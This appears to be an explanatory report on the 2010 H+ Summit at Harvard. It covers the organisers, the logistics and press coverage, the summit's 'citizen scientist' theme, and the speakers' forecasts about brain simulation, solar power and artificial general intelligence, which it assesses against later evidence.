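# The H+ Summit at Harvard, June 2010: "The Rise of the Citizen Scientist"

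## What was the H+ Summit at Harvard, and who organised it?

The H+ Summit at Harvard was a two-day conference on transhumanism, held on 12 and 13 June 2010 at the Harvard University Science Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The non-profit Humanity+ organised it with an undergraduate club, the Harvard College Future Society. The announced theme was "The Rise of the Citizen Scientist". About 50 to 60 people spoke, most of them for about ten minutes, on subjects including quantum computers, preserved brains, video games and military robots.

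Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease, limited intelligence and other human constraints. The science journalist Ronald Bailey, who covered the summit for Reason in *Plastic Brains, Femmebots, and Aliens Watching TV*, described transhumanists as people who want science to improve human minds and bodies radically, "including making death voluntary". He added that critics such as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

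Humanity+, often shortened to H+, began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association and later changed its name. In a blog post about the summit, *H+ Summit @ Harvard* (2010), a dues-paying member thought the new name was a good step towards winning goodwill outside the movement, but a superficial one if no action followed. The organisation still exists, and its *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications* lists its causes as healthy longevity, ethical advances in AI, nanotechnology and open democracy.

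Several of the speakers also expected a singularity, a period in which machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence and change would become too fast to foresee. Its best-known advocate is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. h+ Magazine's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes his definition of it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". People often hold the two ideas together, but a person can want a longer life without expecting superhuman machines.

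The Harvard meeting was the second H+ Summit. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Humanity+ Summit and Biopolitics of Popular Culture Seminar* (2009), the first took place on 5 and 6 December 2009 at EON Reality, a virtual-reality company, in Irvine, California. It followed a seminar the day before on how films and fiction portray new technology. To draw a crowd to the second summit, the organisers had Kurzweil; Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica; and Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist who works on reversing ageing. The Humanity+ member counted all three as keynote speakers. In *What to expect at the H+ Summit*, Humanity+'s chairman, David Orban, exempted only Wolfram and Kurzweil from the rule that talks should be short.

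### Who did the work

Orban ran the event with Alex Lightman, the executive director of Humanity+, who introduced many of the speakers. Their partners at Harvard were a group of student volunteers and Kevin Jain, an undergraduate who had founded the Future Society and was its president.

The advance notices disagree about which group was in charge. Boing Boing (2010) named Humanity+ as the host, "in cooperation with" the club. George Dvorsky, a bioethics blogger and one of the speakers, wrote in *Speaking at the H+ Summit at Harvard, June 11-12* (2010) that the club was hosting and organising the summit in cooperation with Humanity+, though he got the dates wrong by a day. Jain's account is closer to Dvorsky's. Jain told Ari Schulman, who was covering the summit for The New Atlantis (2010), that his group had handled much of the organising. Schulman had some doubts. He wrote that this would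 be impressive for such a small club if true, but that it would be odd for Humanity+ to put its name to an event without doing the work.

Humanity+'s officers gave the students a good deal of credit, but also described their own part in the organising. Orban wrote of spending a couple of intense months organising the summit "together with Alex Lightman, Kevin Jain" and others. Orban opened the conference on Saturday morning by thanking Lightman as conference coordinator and the Future Society as the body "hosting and organizing" (*H+ Summit 2010 @ Harvard*, Orban, 2010). *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit* (Scarlato, 2010) reports that on Sunday Lightman brought forward some of the students as the people who had made a conference at Harvard possible. The Humanity+ member had heard that Jain was instrumental in securing the venue.

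Probably the students secured the hall and did much of the local work, while Lightman and Orban handled the programme, the stream and the publicity. No surviving document records how they divided the tasks. The speakers included Ben Goertzel, Humanity+'s vice chairman; David Pearce, a co-founder; and James Hughes, its first director. Their inclusion suggests that the organisation helped shape the programme. But Jain could explain to Schulman why the programme had so many speakers, so the students may have had a say in it too.

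Jain and his vice-president told the audience that they had started the club earlier that year, which could mean the calendar or academic year. No later record gives a more exact date. Marshall, in *Future Society Meets To Discuss Human Existence*, a 2012 report for the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, wrote that Jain had founded the club "two years ago as a freshman" and gave his class as 2014. A member of that class would normally have arrived in autumn 2010, after the June summit. Either one of those details is wrong or Jain took more than four years to finish his degree.

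### Format, audience and recordings

Each speaker had a ten-minute slot. Orban wrote that he wanted the talks short "to generate maximum impact". Bailey found that Saturday's talks were roughly about enhanced brains in the morning and artificial brains in the afternoon. Sunday was more mixed. De Grey spoke early, philosophers and ethicists followed, the Atari founder Nolan Bushnell gave a history of the video game, and the audience saw the premiere of an animated film about mitochondria, the structures that power cells. A ticket cost $300, with discounts for students, Harvard and MIT alumni, and friends of Humanity+. Saturday evening's party was in a converted garage full of electronics, with a keg of beer.

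Audience members were supposed to ask their questions through Twitter, even if they were sitting in the hall. Orban explained at the start that he wanted people watching the live stream in other countries, including organised listening groups in Moscow, St Petersburg and Melbourne, to have the same chance to ask. He and Lightman, as moderators, would put the questions to the speakers if they found time to read them out. Schulman, in his first post from the hall for The New Atlantis, guessed that the organisers had chosen Twitter "just to avoid seeming behind the times", though Orban had given a better reason.

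The stream was free, and in The Kurzweil Library's *H+ Summit @ Harvard this weekend to be streamed live, free* (2010), Orban promised that it would have unlimited capacity and play on iPhones and iPads. Humanity+ also planned to record every talk in high definition and release the videos in the following weeks under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse a work if they credit its maker.

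It is unclear how far Humanity+ carried out that plan. Within days, the longevity blog Fight Aging! published *Humanity+ Summit 2010 Coverage and Video* (2010), which directed readers to an archive of the streams on the video site Livestream. The Humanity+ member had already posted video of Kurzweil's keynote and one other talk. But when Wolfram|Alpha (2010) directed its readers to a transcript of Wolfram's keynote, one of them asked whether a video would follow.

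The easily accessible record is mostly text. Wolfram (2010) published a transcript of his talk on his company's blog on 6 July, and many of the speakers had put their slides online before the event. Bryan Bishop transcribed a large share of the other talks, describing himself in a header as sitting at the back of the room "typing furiously". His transcripts contain gaps, stray question marks and misheard names. In *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking*, his transcript of Kurzweil's talk, the science writer John Horgan appears as "John Vorgan".

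Nobody seems to have published an exact attendance count. Orban advertised more than 50 speakers and Boing Boing 60. Both figures predate the event, so late additions and withdrawals could explain the difference. Marshall's article gives the only figure for the whole gathering, more than 400 "attendees and speakers". If that is right, the paying and invited audience in the hall was roughly 350, but Marshall was writing two years later and gave no source. The number of people who watched the stream is unknown.

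Bailey, who knew the movement's earlier gatherings, saw far more women than in past years among both speakers and attendees, and thought the average age had dropped from middle age to the late twenties and early thirties. Schulman wrote in a post for The New Atlantis that most attendees were male and predominantly white. He also noted the number of women speaking, "far more than the lone one" at the previous Singularity Summit, a rival conference he had covered in New York in 2009. The two accounts are compatible, since the share of men could have fallen and still been a majority. Neither reporter counted attendees. The closest thing to a survey was when a speaker, Melanie Swan, asked who had taken a genetic test, and Schulman estimated that a quarter of the room raised their hands.

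### The witnesses

Nearly everyone who wrote about the summit at length had a stake in it or a quarrel with it.

Schulman covered the summit as a critic of transhumanism for Futurisms, a blog of The New Atlantis. He told a commenter that the blog's and journal's work showed why they opposed transhumanism. His editors had announced his coverage in advance and questioned whether "summit" was too grand a word for such a gathering. Fight Aging! called the Futurisms writers "deathists", but one of its own readers objected that the blog was "pretty darn good" and that transhumanists should welcome criticism. When the speaker Ramez Naam told Schulman at the party that he had misdescribed Naam's talk, Schulman updated the post to correct it.

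Bailey reported on the summit and also gave a talk there, on what he saw as the threat of democratic majorities to transhumanism. He disclosed a $50 gift to the foundation of another speaker, John Smart. He missed all of Sunday, so his article covers only the first day.

The most methodical account is the running log that Ben Scarlato kept for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement. IEET's *Join Us At H+ Summit at Harvard* (2010) had advertised seven of the institute's own people among the speakers, including de Grey, Goertzel, Hughes and Dvorsky. Scarlato was friendly to almost every speaker, but he was frank about lapses in his coverage. In *Day 1 Afternoon of H+ Summit* (2010), he admitted to being distracted for the first part of one talk and sent readers to the slides.

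The other outlets had even closer ties to the summit. The technology news site Singularity Hub was a media sponsor. Science 2.0 (2010) was the summit's official blog and offered its readers 20 per cent off the ticket, which it said it had preferred to taking money for promotion. The Kurzweil Library is a keynote speaker's website.

Large newspapers might have given a more detached account of the summit, and at least one mentioned it. The Boston Globe's *Biotech movement hopes to spur rise of citizen scientists* (2010), published at the start of August, seven weeks after the summit, mentioned the conference and its theme and described one speaker's amateur-science project. The article was mainly about the wider movement for open and amateur science and did not report on the two days themselves. The New York Times published a long feature about Kurzweil and the singularity on the weekend of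 the summit, and Lightman told the Sunday audience that the paper had quoted Hughes the day before. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* dismissed the feature as an "enormous puff piece" on what the blogger called a cult.

### How the event ran

Schulman made the sharpest complaints about the organisation. The first session began about fifteen minutes late, which he reckoned was a slot and a half, though at that stage he still thought the organisers were keeping strict time. By the end he reported that proceedings had constantly run about twenty minutes behind, that the delay had eliminated every scheduled question session, and that questions sent by Twitter had also gone unanswered. People in the audience shouted comments at the speakers instead. Most speakers seemed to him rushed and unpractised, and a remarkable number were promoting small projects of their own. The room had no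 stage, and speakers stood almost underneath the screen, craning to see their slides.

Judging by other accounts, Schulman's "Every single one" is likely to be right about the question sessions between the short talks but is doubtful for Kurzweil's keynote. Orban had planned a session after every three or four speakers, and Scarlato's log of Saturday afternoon covers ten speakers without recording one. Kurzweil began his keynote by saying he would hurry so that there could be some dialogue, and the log on the IEET site closes with a standing ovation and the line "Now for a Q&A with Alex Lightman." Bishop's transcript ends with Kurzweil thanking the audience. Lightman may have announced a session that never took place, or Bishop may have stopped typing when the talk was over.

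There is better evidence for the shouting. The New Atlantis reports that during Goertzel's talk on artificial intelligence, somebody called out that the machines might decide to wipe people out "like parasites". Scarlato noted that people in the crowd asked questions during the physicist Seth Lloyd's talk, and Lloyd answered at least one, so not all the interruptions were heckling. Schulman believed the worst offender was Lightman, trying to be friendly, but allowed that it might have been another organiser. His caution was sensible, because he had elsewhere captioned a photograph of Orban with Lightman's name. Still, the Humanity+ member, watching by stream, saw Lightman interrupt a talk on Sunday to announce that Humanity+ had bought back its magazine. Orban had warned everybody on the first morning that announcements would come "at unexpected moments".

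Equipment failed as well, particularly Apple computers on the first day. During one of the longer waits, Schulman overheard a woman say, apparently without irony, "I hate technology." Scarlato, describing a similar problem, wrote that when Goertzel's video would not play, somebody in the "wonderful audience" produced the right cable. Much of the difference between the two men's reports comes from temperament and allegiance, and they seldom disagree on the facts.

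Jain responded to the complaint about the crowded bill by telling Schulman that the idea had been to include a wide variety of presenters, not just the usual luminaries. Schulman called that a worthy goal but proposed pursuing it with fewer speakers and with slots based on the substance of a talk instead of the speaker's fame. He would have given more time to Hughes, Dvorsky, the ethicist Patrick Lin and the neuroscientist Lauren Silbert, and much less to Wolfram and Kurzweil. His criticism is fair by the organisers' own standard, because they set out to look past the luminaries but gave the two longest slots to the most famous men on the programme.

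### Afterwards

By October 2010, Humanity+ had opened registration for its next conference, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ @ Caltech Conference 12/4-5* (2010). The conference took place on 4 and 5 December at the Beckman Institute of the California Institute of Technology. *Humanity+ @Caltech* lists four main sessions, each on one area of transhumanist thought, which made the programme more neatly organised than Harvard's.

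The student club did not stay as active. When Marshall visited its first meeting of the 2012 school year, eight students came. Jain drew them a diagram of six epochs of evolution, from chaos to complex order, and said they had to consider where people would be in 10,000 years. By his account, the club was still working out its identity.

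## What did "citizen scientist" mean at the summit?

The phrase "citizen science" was already loosely defined when Humanity+ adopted it. In the mid-1990s the American ornithologist Rick Bonney used it for projects in which amateurs, such as birdwatchers, collect data for professionals. The British sociologist Alan Irwin, working separately, used it in a more political sense, to mean opening science, and decisions about science, to the public. Speakers at Harvard used both meanings, along with several others that they seem to have invented for the summit.

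### Lightman's opening argument

Alex Lightman explained the theme on Saturday morning. According to an unsigned post in The New Atlantis (2010), he divided research into big science, such as the Apollo programme; small science, meaning most university-funded work; and citizen science. He mainly argued that new instruments and new ways of communicating were making it easier for people without university funding to take part.

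Lightman also gave transhumanists a particular reason to care. People who live longer are exposed to more catastrophic risks, he argued, so everyone should help to produce the science that averts them. The risk does rise with lifespan. If a global disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening in any given year, somebody who lives for 80 years has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing it, and somebody who lives for 1,000 years has a 63 per cent chance. His conclusion is harder to accept, because a longer life gives people a stronger motive to prevent disasters without making them any better at it. Amateur astronomers do sometimes find asteroids that pass near the Earth, but deflecting one would be a job for what Lightman called big science.

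Another speaker, whom Schulman tentatively identified as Alex Backer, made the related point that living longer would force people to think more about the future. Schulman replied in The New Atlantis that this was only "self-interest tempering self-interest", since the speaker was concerned with his own future and not his children's. That is a fair comment on motives, but people acting out of self-interest could still avert a disaster.

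Lightman's historical examples were Newton, Franklin and Einstein. The unsigned post objected that they were exceptional geniuses rather than ordinary members of the public. Two of them also had scientific jobs for much of their careers. Newton became a fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1667 and Lucasian professor of mathematics at the university in 1669, and he still held that post when he published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687. He did important early work at home while plague had closed the university, but he had just taken his degree there.

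Einstein is a better example, but only in 1905, when he published special relativity while examining patents in Bern. Even then, he had trained in physics at the Zurich polytechnic, and by the time he completed general relativity in 1915 he had a salaried research post in Berlin. Franklin fits best, because he made his money as a printer, retired at 42 and studied electricity without any scientific post, though few people then or now could afford to do the same.

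### Volunteers

Darlene Cavalier, who ran the blog Science Cheerleader, used "citizen scientist" much as Bonney had, to mean a volunteer who contributed to research projects. She had recently set up a website, Science for Citizens, to help volunteers find projects. In *The Rise of the Citizen Scientist, at the H+ Summit @Harvard*, Cavalier (2010) told her readers that the summit's theme was relevant to the site and offered them a discount code.

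Her slides gave the number of citizen scientists as 50 million worldwide and reported that 46 per cent of 150 people surveyed (69 people) held graduate degrees. With a random sample of that size, the true share would probably be within about eight percentage points of 46, but surveys of volunteers are rarely random, and people with degrees may be more likely to come across one and fill it in. The figure is decent evidence that citizen science attracted many highly educated people, but not that nearly half of the 50 million had been to graduate school. One of her readers, commenting on the slides at Science Cheerleader's *Your future buckle up and put both hands on the wheel*, wondered whether educated, affluent and internet-active people were just the ones who cared to join in, and suggested outreach to everybody else.

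Schulman thought Cavalier's talk was the most tangible so far on the theme, but he was less sure that it described anything new. He wrote in The New Atlantis that her stories were of amateur astronomers and entomologists making small discoveries, while specialised academics were increasingly doing the most important science. He thought it would be noteworthy if people outside universities were regularly publishing in peer-reviewed journals, but she had given little sign that they were.

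This strict test excludes most of what Cavalier was describing. A volunteer who counts fireflies for an ecologist may supply data the ecologist could not afford to collect, but the ecologist's name goes on the paper.

### Cheap instruments

Timothy Marzullo wanted amateurs to have their own equipment. He was an electrophysiologist, trained to record the electrical activity of living cells, and had co-founded the company Backyard Brains. He told the audience that a student who wanted to see a nerve impulse normally had to keep asking laboratories for a place, perhaps wash dishes for a while, and wait until about age 21 to use a $30,000 rig. His alternative was the SpikerBox, a small amplifier built from off-the-shelf chips, which he demonstrated on a cockroach leg.

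Nerve cells signal with spikes, which are changes in voltage that last about a thousandth of a second. A cockroach's leg has many nerve cells, and they keep working for some time after the leg is detached. The experimenter pushes two metal pins into the leg. When a nerve cell near the pins fires, it produces a voltage difference between them that is far too small to drive a loudspeaker. The SpikerBox amplifies it enough for the loudspeaker to play each spike as a pop. The leg is covered in barbs, which are sense organs. When Marzullo blew on the barbs, they bent, and the nerve cells attached to them fired.

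The output could also go to a free iPhone app that plotted voltage against time, as a laboratory oscilloscope does. Marzullo (2010) said customers had asked for it. The app had a threshold setting to help pick out large spikes from the background noise. The amplifier was sensitive enough to pick up mobile phones, so noise could also be a problem in the hall.

Marzullo told his listeners that they had now heard their first brain cells. They had actually heard sensory cells in a leg, but brain cells fire in much the same way, which is what he wanted schoolchildren to understand. He had counted more than 1,600 people who had heard spikes for the first time through the company's efforts, some of them on the subway and on aeroplanes. He had chosen insects partly because no regulations restricted their use, and had made the circuit large enough for students to solder themselves. He also described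 a device costing less than $100 that steered an insect with electrical pulses to its antennae, and joked that he was saving taxpayers money because the US military's research agency was funding similar work.

All of this is closer to education than to research. A child with a SpikerBox repeats an observation that physiologists have been making for about a century. But someone who owns the instrument can also use it to investigate a new question without anyone's permission.

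### Genomes and garages

Melanie Swan's citizen scientists studied themselves. In *diygenomics*, the transcript of her talk, Swan described a project in which people used commercial genetic test results to run their own health studies. She argued that DNA sequencing was improving about tenfold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for computer chips, and that ordinary people had a critical role in using the data.

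The project's first study looked at two genetic mutations linked to a vitamin deficiency. (The transcript has "vitamin D12", presumably a slip for B12.) The participants took a series of supplements and used blood tests to see which ones helped. Swan's group had planned 25 more studies, on subjects including cholesterol, productivity and risk-taking.

The people running the study also took the pills, which is an obvious weakness in the design. This may not matter much for the vitamins, since expectations can't easily change a blood level. It would matter a great deal for productivity, because a person who expects to get more done on a supplement may well report having done so. This is why participants in professional trials aren't told which treatment they are getting.

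Bryan Bishop, the transcriber, spoke about biotechnology and engineering done in garages by people who build or borrow the equipment and share what they learn. These amateurs would do their own laboratory work, which Swan's participants could leave to a testing company. The do-it-yourself biologists were visible at the summit, as Orban credited them with organising Saturday's beer party.

People who were not on the programme shared the enthusiasm. A few days before the summit, Fernhout (2010) told an open manufacturing mailing list, in *My hypothetical H+ Summit presentation*, that he was thinking of driving over to meet Bishop and another speaker, Joseph Jackson. He had also sketched a talk that he did not expect to give.

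Backer presented a website where amateurs could publish their results without peer review, the process in which other experts check a paper before a journal accepts it. This would appeal to outsiders because no editor could reject a paper for its author's lack of a university post. But readers would lose a filter. A physicist reading an unreviewed paper by a well-known colleague can consider the colleague's reputation, while readers of an unknown amateur have only the paper, which most of them cannot judge for themselves. Such a site could work if competent people were willing to spend time criticising papers after publication. It still would not meet Schulman's test, which was publication in peer-reviewed journals.

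Others used the phrase more broadly. The neuroscientist Ed Boyden opened his talk by saying that about half a dozen people were starting projects through a volunteer programme in his group at MIT (Boyden, 2010). These amateurs were working within a professional laboratory. The summit's official blog, Science 2.0, called itself the world's biggest citizen science site because laypeople could write for it alongside researchers and journalists. That definition included people who only wrote about science.

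### Goertzel's "beginner's mind"

Ben Goertzel proposed the widest definition in an essay on the theme. He identified citizen scientists by their "beginner's mind", a Zen Buddhist term for approaching a subject without an expert's preconceptions. Professionals could therefore qualify, and he included Aubrey de Grey and Kenneth Hayworth, a Harvard researcher who studied preserved brains.

This definition has some merit. De Grey and Hayworth both pursued aims that most of their colleagues regarded as eccentric, and an outsider's attitude may matter more to such work than how the researcher is paid. On paper, the definition also excludes professors who never question their field's assumptions and amateurs with a fixed idea.

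Goertzel's definition gives odd results, though. Cavalier's volunteers mostly follow a procedure somebody else wrote, and project organizers usually want them to stick to it. A birdwatcher who fills in the same form every Sunday for 20 years is a citizen scientist by almost any other definition, but might not be by Goertzel's. Hardly any scientist would admit to having a closed mind, so nobody could use the definition to count citizen scientists or to say whether they were on the rise. It was more useful for fitting the people Humanity+ had already invited under the conference's title.

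### How much of the programme was about it?

Schulman wrote on the first day that the theme was "sort of a random and low-level one" and that only a handful of speakers would address it directly. In his closing post for The New Atlantis he called it "barely a footnote". The programme largely supports his view. Orban's own preview listed citizen science as one of about a dozen topics, and at least six of the 50 to 60 speakers, roughly a tenth, made it a main subject: Lightman, Cavalier, Marzullo, Swan, Bishop and Backer.

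Many more speakers mentioned citizen scientists. Scarlato's log for Sunday lists 15 talks and includes the phrase in at least six of them. De Grey said his topic, the public's understanding of which scientific breakthroughs matter, was especially relevant to citizen scientists. Morris Johnson of Lifespan Pharma wanted regulators to leave citizen scientists free to look after their own bodies. James Hughes traced the idea to the Enlightenment, when natural philosophers moved freely between subjects. Heather Schlegel said citizen scientists could experiment with their identities in video games and on social networks. Nolan Bushnell said citizen scientists had discovered that classrooms were obsolete.

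George Dvorsky ended his talk with a list of next steps for the citizen scientist, which included promoting animal personhood and opposing patents on life. Both are political campaigns. In most of the six talks, the speaker could have replaced "citizen scientist" with "you" without changing the meaning.

The other main charge, from the unsigned New Atlantis post, was that most of the subjects were very distant from the concerns of ordinary citizens. This charge is weaker, because although mind uploading is certainly a minority interest, the speakers also discussed depression, ageing, schools and physical pain. Subjects remote from daily life, such as galaxies, can also suit amateurs. Cavalier, replying to Schulman, described volunteers as improving the world "one firefly, lizard, river, or galaxy at a time".

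The same post complained that transhumanists want to leave citizenship behind. Lightman was not using the word in that sense, as the post conceded in an update, but Cavalier partly was. After the summit she invited her readers to join a network she was setting up with Arizona State University, the Boston Museum of Science and others, through which the public could help assess new technologies before governments made policy on them. This was close to what Irwin had meant, but in tension with Ronald Bailey's talk, which warned the summit audience against letting majorities vote on such technologies.

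Cavalier conceded to Schulman that citizen science seemed only marginally connected to transhumanism. She found the transhumanists friendly and enthusiastic about her volunteers, but wrote on Science Cheerleader that they didn't define citizen science quite as she did and were more interested in taking control of evolution and achieving immortality. Her opinion deserves some weight because she knew more about citizen science than most people on the programme and had no quarrel with her hosts.

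### What became of the projects

Cavalier's website is now called SciStarter and offers more than 3,000 research projects, events and tools. Backyard Brains has also lasted. A 2014 page on its blog now has a 2025 copyright line and links to a shop and a newsletter. The page also has the hashtag "#roboroach", after the product that grew out of Marzullo's remote-controlled insects.

Alexandra Elbakyan, then a researcher on connecting brains to machines, spoke about computer chips that might add seamlessly to a person's conscious experience. Bailey reported in Reason that she cited work at New York University on wires thinner than a red blood cell, which surgeons might one day thread through the brain's capillaries to reach individual nerve cells. As far as the record shows, she did not talk about citizen science, though she later did more than any other speaker to help people outside universities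 read research.

In 2011 Elbakyan founded Sci-Hub, a website that gives free access to paywalled research papers. Publishers have sued it for copyright infringement. In 2016 she defended it by Skype at a symposium at the University of North Texas, in a talk titled "Why Science is Better with Communism?" (Elbakyan 2016, *Transcript and translation of Sci-Hub presentation*). No evidence connects the summit to her founding of the site.

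## What did the speakers predict about artificial intelligence and the singularity?

Ray Kurzweil gave the summit's fullest argument for a singularity and included dates. The Kurzweil Library's *Kurzweil to discuss the brain at H+ Summit* (2010) had announced his keynote as "The Democratization of Disruptive Change", but Bishop's transcript gives the title as "The Power of Hierarchical Thinking". The subject, how soon people would understand the brain well enough to build one, barely changed.

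### Kurzweil's doublings

Kurzweil started from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. He said that each technology reaches a limit and then another takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could get no smaller, and then moved to transistors. He counted five such technologies in the history of computing and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth.

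As a student at MIT, he had used a computer that filled a building. The one he carried in 2010 was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold improvement, or about 30 doublings. He expected another billionfold improvement within 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months.

Kurzweil argued that people underestimate exponential growth because they expect change to continue at its present rate. Halfway through the Human Genome Project's schedule, scientists had sequenced 1 per cent of the genome, and sceptics called the project a failure. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, so the project was only seven doublings from completion. By Kurzweil's account, it finished a year early.

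He applied the same arithmetic to solar power. He said that the sun delivers about 10,000 times as much energy as people need, and that the amount they captured had been doubling every two years for 20 years. According to both the transcript and the live log at IEET, he said solar was only eight doublings from meeting all the world's energy needs. At that rate, it would take 16 years, until 2026.

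Kurzweil's prediction about solar power was badly wrong. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar produced 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts that at 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity. But Kurzweil was talking about all energy, including the fuel in cars, boilers and furnaces. Solar supplied about 10 exajoules out of a total of more than 600, which is under 2 per cent.

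That comparison slightly understates solar's contribution. Carbon Brief explains that the total includes all the energy in coal, oil and gas, most of which escapes as waste heat when people burn them. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost this way, and leaving it out would raise solar's share to roughly 5 per cent.

Solar output did grow exponentially, rising more than tenfold between 2015 and 2025, but it doubled about every three years instead of every two. Kurzweil's starting point was also wrong. For eight doublings to meet all the world's energy needs, solar would have had to supply about 0.4 per cent of them in 2010. Even in 2015 it produced only 256 terawatt-hours, according to Ember, which was less than 0.2 per cent. If solar kept doubling every three years, it would match today's total energy supply in about 2043, or in the late 2030s not counting waste heat.

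### Does a short genome mean a simple brain?

Kurzweil argued that the brain could be simulated partly because the instructions for building it are short. The genome is very repetitive, with some sequences recurring hundreds of thousands of times, so software could compress it to about 50 million bytes, or perhaps 25 million. He estimated that this was equivalent to about half a million lines of code. The brain has trillions of connections, but it produces them by repeating a few designs, and he concluded that people could work those designs out. He compared the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture generated by a very short formula.

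He was most interested in the design of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain in mammals. He described it as about a billion pattern recognisers, all built alike and arranged in a hierarchy. A low-level recogniser might detect the crossbar of a capital A and pass the result up to others that recognise letters, while recognisers of the same kind much higher up detect irony.

Kurzweil gave 2029 as his date. The head of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, had told him on a panel to expect a human-scale cortex by 2018. Kurzweil thought it might have the right number of parts by then but would not yet work. He was right to doubt the 2018 date, since Blue Brain worked mostly on rodent brains until it ended in 2024.

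In August 2010, after Kurzweil had made the same argument in another talk, the biologist PZ Myers attacked it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers wrote that the design of the brain is not in the genome. The genome holds a set of molecular tools, and a brain develops as billions of cells use them while responding to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, it would take up about 12 bytes, but biologists could not have worked out its function from those bytes. They had to find out by experiment how it affected other proteins.

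Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and had used the genome's size only to answer critics such as John Horgan, who had said that simulating a brain would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. He also pointed out that his estimate had been two decades, not the one decade Myers reported.

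In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) was not satisfied with the reply. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in a processor and conclude that all the operating systems and games that run on it must be simple. By this stage, Kurzweil and Myers both accepted that reverse-engineering the brain would require examining the brain itself, as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted.

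Kurzweil is right that repetition can make a design much shorter than a list of its parts. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he had estimated that the brain's connections hold a million times more data than the genome, and attributed the difference to processes that start randomly and then organise themselves. But anyone who wanted to use his 25 million bytes would have to simulate both those processes and the experience that shapes a brain after birth. A short description can also be very hard to find, as with the Mandelbrot set, whose formula few people could recover from a picture alone.

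Myers's best point was that nobody knew what fraction of the brain scientists understood, so Kurzweil could not count the doublings that remained. Geneticists, by contrast, could say when they had sequenced 1 per cent of the genome because they knew roughly how long it was.

### More direct routes

The AI researchers on the programme hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without simulating a whole brain first. Ben Goertzel gave the most detailed timetable. According to Reason, he expected robot children and a network of robot scientists by 2020. He expected many AIs to be linked across the world by 2030, with people "jacked into" the network through their nerves, and minds that were part artificial and part natural to appear around 2040. According to Scarlato, he said that an AI toddler could arrive in two or three years with enough funding, and that Kurzweil's date of 2045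 for the singularity was roughly right.

Goertzel had been more optimistic before. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and three years later he told an audience that seven years were left (The New Atlantis, 2009). He had always said that the ten years depended on people really trying. A forecast with that condition is hard to refute, because the forecaster can always blame a lack of effort or money.

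His own attempt was OpenCog, an open-source project. OpenCog stores knowledge as a network of linked concepts, and several programs work on the network together. One draws logical inferences, another evolves small procedures by trial and selection, and a third selects which concepts to focus on. Goertzel showed a video of a virtual dog learning behaviour from rewards, then one of a real robot using the same code to avoid obstacles. The robot's task was harder because software in a virtual world can look up that an object is a chair, while a robot has to work it out from sensor data.

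Itamar Arel, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, thought the necessary pieces already existed. He wanted to copy the way the cortex processes the senses in layers. The lowest layer might pick out edges in an image, the next would combine them into shapes, and higher layers would represent whole objects. A second system would learn from rewards which actions worked, including actions whose benefits came much later. Arel believed this combination could start an AI revolution within a few years, and he hoped to demonstrate something in a year or two. He had been nearly as confident in 2009. Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009* reports that he put artificial general intelligence about ten years away and that most of the audience disagreed.

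Noah Goodman of MIT presented Church, a programming language for reasoning under uncertainty. A programmer describes how events might come about, and the computer works backwards from observations to their likely causes. For example, if 10 people in 100 have colds, and 80 per cent of them cough but only 10 per cent of the others do, then eight people cough because of a cold and nine for other reasons. Someone who coughs therefore has a 47 per cent chance of having a cold. Church could do the same for models with far more causes. Goodman thought that people reason in much this way, and that the language was a big step towards flexible machine intelligence.

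Geordie Rose had looked up hundreds of definitions of intelligence online. They contradicted one another, and a few would have excluded human beings, but all of them mentioned learning. His company, D-Wave, built quantum processors out of superconductors, which had to be kept within four degrees of absolute zero. The machines worked on optimisation problems, which involve finding the best of a huge number of combinations. Learning is often a problem of this kind. For example, a program that learns to recognise cars must find the settings that produce the fewest mistakes. Rose said his machines had already helped to produce the best car detector ever made. He did not think human brains use quantum mechanics, so in his view a quantum learner would be a new kind of mind.

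### Wolfram's rule

Stephen Wolfram was more cautious about dates, for a reason that he illustrated with a cellular automaton. This is a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. In the one he calls rule 30, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left-hand neighbour is white, the cell turns black when either it or its right-hand neighbour is black. If the left-hand neighbour is black, it turns black only when both of the others are white. Starting from one black cell, the first five rows are:

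```
    ■
   ■■■
  ■■□□■
 ■■□■■■■
■■□□■□□□■
```

Rule 30 soon produces a pattern that looks random, and Wolfram claims that the only general way to find row 1,000 is to work through all the rows before it. He calls this computational irreducibility. Under a simpler rule, where each row is a solid black bar two cells wider than the last, anyone could immediately work out that row 1,000 has 1,999 black cells. Wolfram (2010) argued in *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition* that computational irreducibility is common in nature and in history, which makes the future fundamentally hard to predict.

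Kurzweil's answer to this sort of objection was that nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas very well. Wolfram also allowed for such cases, which he called pockets of reducibility. The two keynotes are therefore compatible in principle, but they leave open whether a given trend, such as the growth of solar power, is predictable.

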